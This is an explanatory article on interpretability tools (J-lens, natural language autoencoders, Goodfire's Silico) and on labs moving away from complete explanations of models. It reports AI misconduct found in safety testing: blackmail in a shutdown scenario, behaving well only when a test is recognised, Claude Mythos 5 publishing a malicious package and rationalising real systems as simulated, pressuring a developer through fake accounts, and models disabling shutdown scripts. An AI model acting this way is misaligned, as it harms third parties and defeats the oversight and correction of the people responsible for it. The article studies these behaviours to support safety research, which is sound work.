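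The words often describe something the model has detected but not written. The J-lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug while reading faulty code, and a prompt injection, which is text planted to take control of a model, while reading suspicious search results. This can help an engineer whose model has approved faulty code. If the readout contains nothing about an error, the model may have missed the bug. If "bug" or "error" ranks high, the model probably detected the problem but did not report it, and more training on finding bugs might not help.

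To test whether the J-space affects what the model does, the researchers swapped concepts. They measured how far an activation points along two J-lens directions, exchanged the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In a simplified example, an activation with 5 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 units of "French" would end up with 0.5 units of "Spanish" and 5 of "French".

Popular Rationalism describes an experiment in which the model, asked to continue a Spanish passage, kept writing fluent Spanish after this swap. When the model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the same swap changed its answer. The model therefore seems to use the J-space to answer questions about the language, but not to write in it.

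The researchers also split the vector for a concept into its J-space part and the remainder, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space part often changed which concept the model reported, while swapping the remainder rarely did. When they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's small effect almost disappeared. This makes it less likely that the words the J-lens finds merely accompany the computation.

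Finally, they prevented Claude from using the J-space at all. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but could no longer do more complex reasoning.

That result suggests which errors the J-lens can help explain. If a model gives the wrong capital for the state containing Dallas, the readout may show whether "Texas" was ever present. The model may recall a simple fact like a birthday without the J-space, so the readout may contain little about why it produced "14 March 1871". A date also takes several tokens, and the basic J-lens reads only single tokens. The readouts are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next token.

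An engineer can try the method without using Anthropic's models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and Neuronpedia offers readouts for several others.

### Does good behaviour in a test carry over to use?

Anthropic's tools have given engineers some reason to doubt that a model will behave the same way with real users as it does in tests. In one Anthropic safety test, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is hiding an affair. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive, but that patterns for the words "fake" and "fictional" were active before it began its reply. After the researchers removed these patterns, the model blackmailed the executive in some runs.

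If removing the patterns had no other effect, the result suggests that Claude had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. But the patterns might also help the model keep track of what kind of text it is reading, in which case removing them could have disrupted its judgement more generally.

NLAs can be used to measure how common this recognition is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as test-aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed test awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions in coding, though it never wrote that it was being tested, and on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

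A single description is enough for a response to count as aware, so occasional mistakes add up. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, independently each time, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test it found less than the model had openly expressed, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The researchers recommend it only for comparing one set of conversations with another. Some evidence supports that use, since the measured awareness rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and mostly fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

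This uncertainty already affects how people interpret tests of new models. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether they did so because their training had improved or because they recognized they were being evaluated.

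### A commercial debugger

Both of Anthropic's methods produce readings that an engineer has to interpret. Goodfire's Silico, launched in April 2026, lets engineers inspect a model and also change it. In MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, says there is a huge gap between how widely people use language models and how well they understand them. He also objects to the view, which he attributes to the leading labs, that progress requires only more computation and data.

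Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes tools that let customers split a model into features to see what drives a prediction, for example to check whether a biology model relies on real biology. An AI agent plans experiments on the model, runs them and returns the results. Engineers use these tools in a shared workspace that covers training as well as debugging, so they can intervene before a model is finished. For example, Goodfire uses probes as rewards to reduce hallucination.

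The evidence that this works for customers comes mostly from Goodfire. *Understand and debug your AI model* states that the company's approach cost about 90 times less per intervention than using a language model as a judge, "with no degradation in standard benchmarks". The figure probably refers to the hallucination experiment, where rewards from Gemini cost about 90 times as much as rewards from probes. But the Gemini cost was an estimate, and the trained model did slightly worse on the MMLU test. Goodfire also reports that a model for designing materials produced about 30% more viable candidates, and states that Silico works with all types of AI models. Customers have to request access, which makes these claims harder for outsiders to check.

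The table compares Silico with the two methods from Anthropic:

| | NLA | J-lens | Silico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One activation | One activation | A customer's model |
| Output | A few short passages | A ranked list of words | Features, experiment results and a changed model |
| Access needed | The model's activations, and enough computation to train two further models | The model's weights and about 1,000 sample texts | Approval from Goodfire |
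| Test of truth | Rebuild the activation, then check claims by other means | Swap or remove a word's direction and see what changes | Change the model and measure its behaviour |
| Known failure | Invents details | Misses ideas that no single token expresses | Little evidence from outside the company |

### Did Claude Mythos 5 mistake the internet for a simulation?

Anthropic had to rely on such tools after its models attacked real organisations. In each case, a Claude model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

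Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, largely accepted this description and judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. The new investigation compared the model's statements with the rest of the evidence, including its activations.

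Much of that evidence came from testing the model's behaviour, without looking inside it. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result the model had received, without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but the model's original reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but did so far less often during the task.

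The investigators also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the systems were real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when the tool's output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it went on to look for a simulated way to upload the package.

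Anthropic then applied two interpretability tools to the original run. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. The other tool, the template lens or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text. Words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", scored high at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

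The NLA result is weaker than it looks. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, but the NLA description called the page real. The page was real, and a verbalizer often describes the text in the model's context. The word "real" may therefore reflect how the page looked rather than a doubt that the model left out of its reasoning. The T-lens result has a control, but the difference is only 3.4 percentage points.

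Other NLA descriptions suggested that the model was making excuses. The investigators stopped the run to ask whether its actions could cause harm, and the model answered that everything was simulated. For 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), the NLA consistently produced descriptions of this kind. One referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may be harmless, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the description may only summarise the text.

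A similar analysis of an unreleased research model had a better comparison. The investigators asked whether the model would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 responses it indicated that it would not but continued anyway, and in 10 of these the NLA consistently described rationalisation. They found no reliable sign of rationalisation in responses where the model acknowledged that its targets were real and stopped. Although ten cases are not many, this makes it less likely that the verbalizer describes any discussion of the topic as rationalisation.

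Anthropic says the internal evidence on Mythos 5 is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Anthropic's main conclusions, that the model reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, do not depend on evidence from the NLAs or the T-lens.

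But written reasoning can also mislead monitors that read it. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A reliable internal signal would be valuable in such a case, but a signal that is present in 19% of the relevant actions and has an unknown false-alarm rate is not yet reliable enough to serve as a monitor.

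Outsiders can check only part of this investigation. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can judge the company's interpretation of the model's reasoning. But the NLA and T-lens results depend on activations from a model whose weights are not public. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents, with wide access to transcripts and employees.

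## Why have some labs stopped aiming for a complete explanation?

None of the tools that Anthropic applied to Mythos 5 needs a complete explanation of how the model works, but explaining models completely was the long-term aim of the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's team turned to narrower problems in 2025, and Anthropic's did so a year later.

### Google DeepMind's "pragmatic" turn

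Completely reverse-engineering a model would mean recovering every algorithm that training encoded in its weights. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 1 December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up this goal. The team now works on specific problems that matter for whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) turns out well, and it expects partial understanding to be enough.

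Each project needs a proxy task, which stands in for the real problem and gives researchers something measurable to attempt on today's models. To prepare for future models that hide their goals, for example, one group can give a model a secret goal and another group can try to find it. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop new ones only if these fail. They may also explore without a task, but after about two weeks they should look for a way to test their findings.

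The team's main example is Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. So they could show that the test results were misleading while understanding little about how the model recognised a test. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and subtracting those could have been enough to cause the rise, but Nanda and colleagues doubt this.

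In another case, the team studied a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving maths problems in a test environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The explanation may not apply to other models, since some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

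The team changed direction partly because newer models do things worth investigating, such as scheming and gaming their rewards, that earlier ones did not. It also found its own and others' results from ambitious reverse-engineering disappointing. SAEs leave errors that do not seem to be disappearing, and self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. Models now work through many steps and use tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated. There is no sign that models with readable units, such as OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, will become efficient enough to replace the largest systems.

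Nanda and colleagues also regret how they measured progress. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could say what an engineer would gain if the error fell, for example, from 20% to 15%. The team learned more from practical tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts, where ordinary probes did better than SAEs.

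Some basic research continues. Members of the team disagree about how much to do, but they want part of the field to continue reverse-engineering as one bet among several. They still value SAEs for finding things nobody was looking for, and they released Gemma Scope 2 later the same month. They cite the features for familiar and unfamiliar names as one such discovery, but they think that work mattered more as evidence that SAEs are a useful tool for discovery than for what it revealed about hallucination.

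### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic once had a similar aim of understanding models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Its interpretability team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that does not show in a model's text, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

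Lindsey argues that safety work increasingly needs interpretability now. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. A model's written reasoning may also be becoming a less dependable source for explaining its behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

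This weakens one of Google DeepMind's arguments. Nanda and colleagues found models' written reasoning so informative that they sometimes did not need to look inside the model. If models write down less of their reasoning, reading it will reveal less, and methods that read activations will become more valuable. But engineers would still not need a complete explanation, because they can monitor activations with probes or natural language autoencoders.

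Anthropic's team continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. The company still publishes work on models' smallest components. Shone and Dunlap released the second part of their study of single neurons ten days before the update.

The two teams differ in how they explore. In their 2025 post, Nanda and colleagues describe Lindsey as wary of focusing on measurable tasks too early. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character is. After a month or two, the researchers found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent this character, and only then asked whether they could use it to make a model harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues think this open-ended approach suits a team that can examine new models before anyone else, because such a team is likely to find something interesting wherever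 it looks.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan that would reveal, for example, a tendency to deceive or seek power. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked. He also hoped that interpretability would help set bounds on the errors a model could make, so that companies could use the model where a few mistakes would be very harmful.

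The date was early even by Amodei's own forecast. He was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

A scan of this kind does not require a complete explanation, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing what every cell does. Anthropic's new priorities are therefore compatible with Amodei's goal, and may be closer to it than the old ones. But its published results are still far from reliable detection. For example, agents with natural language autoencoders usually failed to find the hidden motive of the misbehaving Claude 3.5 Haiku when they had no access to the training data.

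### The case against a complete explanation

In a 2025 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda had already said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to understand enough for robust guarantees. Robert Wiblin, introducing the interview, described the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead".

Size is part of the problem. If every neuron pole in Qwen3-32B had a correct 20-word description, the 3,276,800 descriptions would total about 66 million words, which would take a person more than two years to read full-time at 250 words a minute. Yet at six characters a word, the text would occupy only about 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 65.5 for the weights. The descriptions would therefore leave a lot out, unless most of the detail in the weights is redundant or unimportant. They also wouldn't cover how poles work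 together, and there are more than 5 trillion possible pairs.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that much of the detail does matter. They think some clear structure accounts for the main features of a network's behaviour, while a long tail of messy rules of thumb also contributes to its performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and later helped to found Anthropic, has similarly suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional.

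Sceptics also point to the history of the field. Researchers gave up on neurons, then put their hopes in SAE features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that by 2025 those hopes had faded too. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement, who had left interpretability out of the 2021 research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, called the change of direction "entirely foreseeable".

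This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers may have abandoned a method for the wrong reason, as Cammarata argues they did with neurons. The success of linear probes is also limited evidence, since researchers can only use a probe to look for faults they have already thought of.

### The case for continuing

If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers can avoid the reconstruction error, one of the main obstacles on Google DeepMind's list. Self-repair and the complexity of long tasks with tools would remain, so his evidence counters only part of the team's case.

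Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares the problem to biology. Biologists have learned a lot about complex systems from imperfect measurements, whereas interpretability researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment as often as their budget allows. Goodfire also estimates that fewer than 150 people in the world were working on interpretability full time in 2025, so progress might have been slow partly because so few people had tried. These are good reasons to expect more discoveries, but they do not show that those discoveries will lead to a complete explanation. Goodfire acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain.

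Understanding may become more useful as it accumulates. An engineer who traces an answer through five neurons needs to understand all five. If a share q of neurons have reliable descriptions, independently of each other, the chance that the whole path is readable is q⁵:

| Share of neurons with reliable descriptions | Chance of reading a path of 5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
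| 98% | 90% |

Explaining longer paths and larger circuits requires a much better map. In the circuit of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement, 98% coverage would still leave about four neurons unexplained. A half-finished map would therefore be nearly useless for this purpose, and judging it by its practical results too early could lead labs to stop the work just before it became useful.

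AI agents could make such a map feasible. Cammarata wants to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale", and agents already wrote and tested descriptions in the study by Tigges and colleagues. If an agent needed ten minutes per pole, 1,000 agents in parallel could cover Qwen3-32B in about 23 days. Someone would still have to check that the agents' descriptions are right. Agents also help researchers who only want partial explanations. Nanda and colleagues count automated investigations among the field's successes.

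Another argument concerns faults that nobody foresees. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users extravagantly. According to Goodfire, expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", but OpenAI had no good way to diagnose the problem. A proxy task could also miss such a fault, because it tests for a problem that researchers have already chosen. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which would score perfectly on a test made of such admissions but miss real deception.

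Task scores may also discourage work that leads to understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods that read activations need more resources than the methods they compete with, and that only the projects with the best scores survive. A commenter on the announcement doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. But they reply that most interpretability researchers already prefer it, so the next researcher would help the field more by choosing a practical problem.

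### Finding the cause of one invented answer

Suppose an engineer wants to know why a model gave "14 March 1871" as the obscure botanist's birthday. If the model wrote no reasoning before the date, the method that explained Gemini's behaviour would not help. The engineer could still begin by comparing the model's answers about other botanists. If transcoders exist for the model, Nanda and colleagues would also treat an attribution graph as a standard tool.

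Partial understanding may be enough to explain why the model answered at all, because the familiar-name features seem to belong to the clear structure that current methods can find. The particular date is harder to explain, because it may come from many weak associations with the century, the profession and the name. If so, it belongs to the long tail that researchers taking the pragmatic approach are willing to leave unexplained, and finding its source would require a much more complete map.

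Most engineers don't need to know where a particular invented date came from, because they just want the model to stop inventing dates. But some would need to know the source of an error. For example, if a model repeatedly accuses a real person of the same invented crime, tracing the source could show whether the error comes from one bad document or from a common association.

Goodfire was too pessimistic when it wrote in 2025 that current methods could explain a model's behaviour only in aggregate, not its individual responses. Anthropic had already traced how a model produced some individual answers, although most of its attempts gave little insight.

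### Guaranteeing that an error will not recur

A guarantee is a much stronger demand, because it covers prompts that nobody has tried. Testing alone can only limit how common an error is. If n independent test questions produce no invented birthday, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate p is below the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. After 10,000 questions without an error, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%. For a service that answered ten million such questions a day, this would allow 3,000 invented birthdays a day. The calculation also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did.

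Partial explanations can help developers remove particular causes of a behaviour, such as the training examples that apparently made Claude reply in Russian. But the same behaviour might also have another cause, which developers cannot rule out if they know only the first.

A complete explanation could in principle rule it out, which is the best argument for continuing to seek one, but the explanation would have to leave no important gaps. Cammarata does not yet understand 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, or between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

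Developers can sometimes get a guarantee by restricting the system instead. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that relies on a fixed database. If the database is correct, developers can know that the program will never invent a birthday without understanding any neurons. Neither restriction nor explanation currently offers a guarantee for a model that writes biographies or legal summaries in its own words.

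### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

While Google DeepMind and Anthropic were moving away from complete explanations, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, a company that still pursues them, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. The article reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

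The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises The Information's account of OpenAI's negotiations with Goodfire in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI was investigating incidents caused by its own models and hoped that Goodfire's methods would help explain them. A senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or working with it in some other way. That price was over four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in its February funding round, as reported in SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026).

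OpenAI did not buy Goodfire. The startup's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

The two companies agreed on a smaller arrangement instead. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with Goodfire and three other outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, using the company's own platform to monitor training runs and trace unexpected behaviour. Lindsey's team now does similar work at Anthropic, so the agreement shows demand for interpretability but does not commit OpenAI to explaining its models completely.

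Outsiders may learn little from the work at first. According to IT之家, the findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire plans to publish some of them as the project proceeds. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's offer of the same access that employees have.
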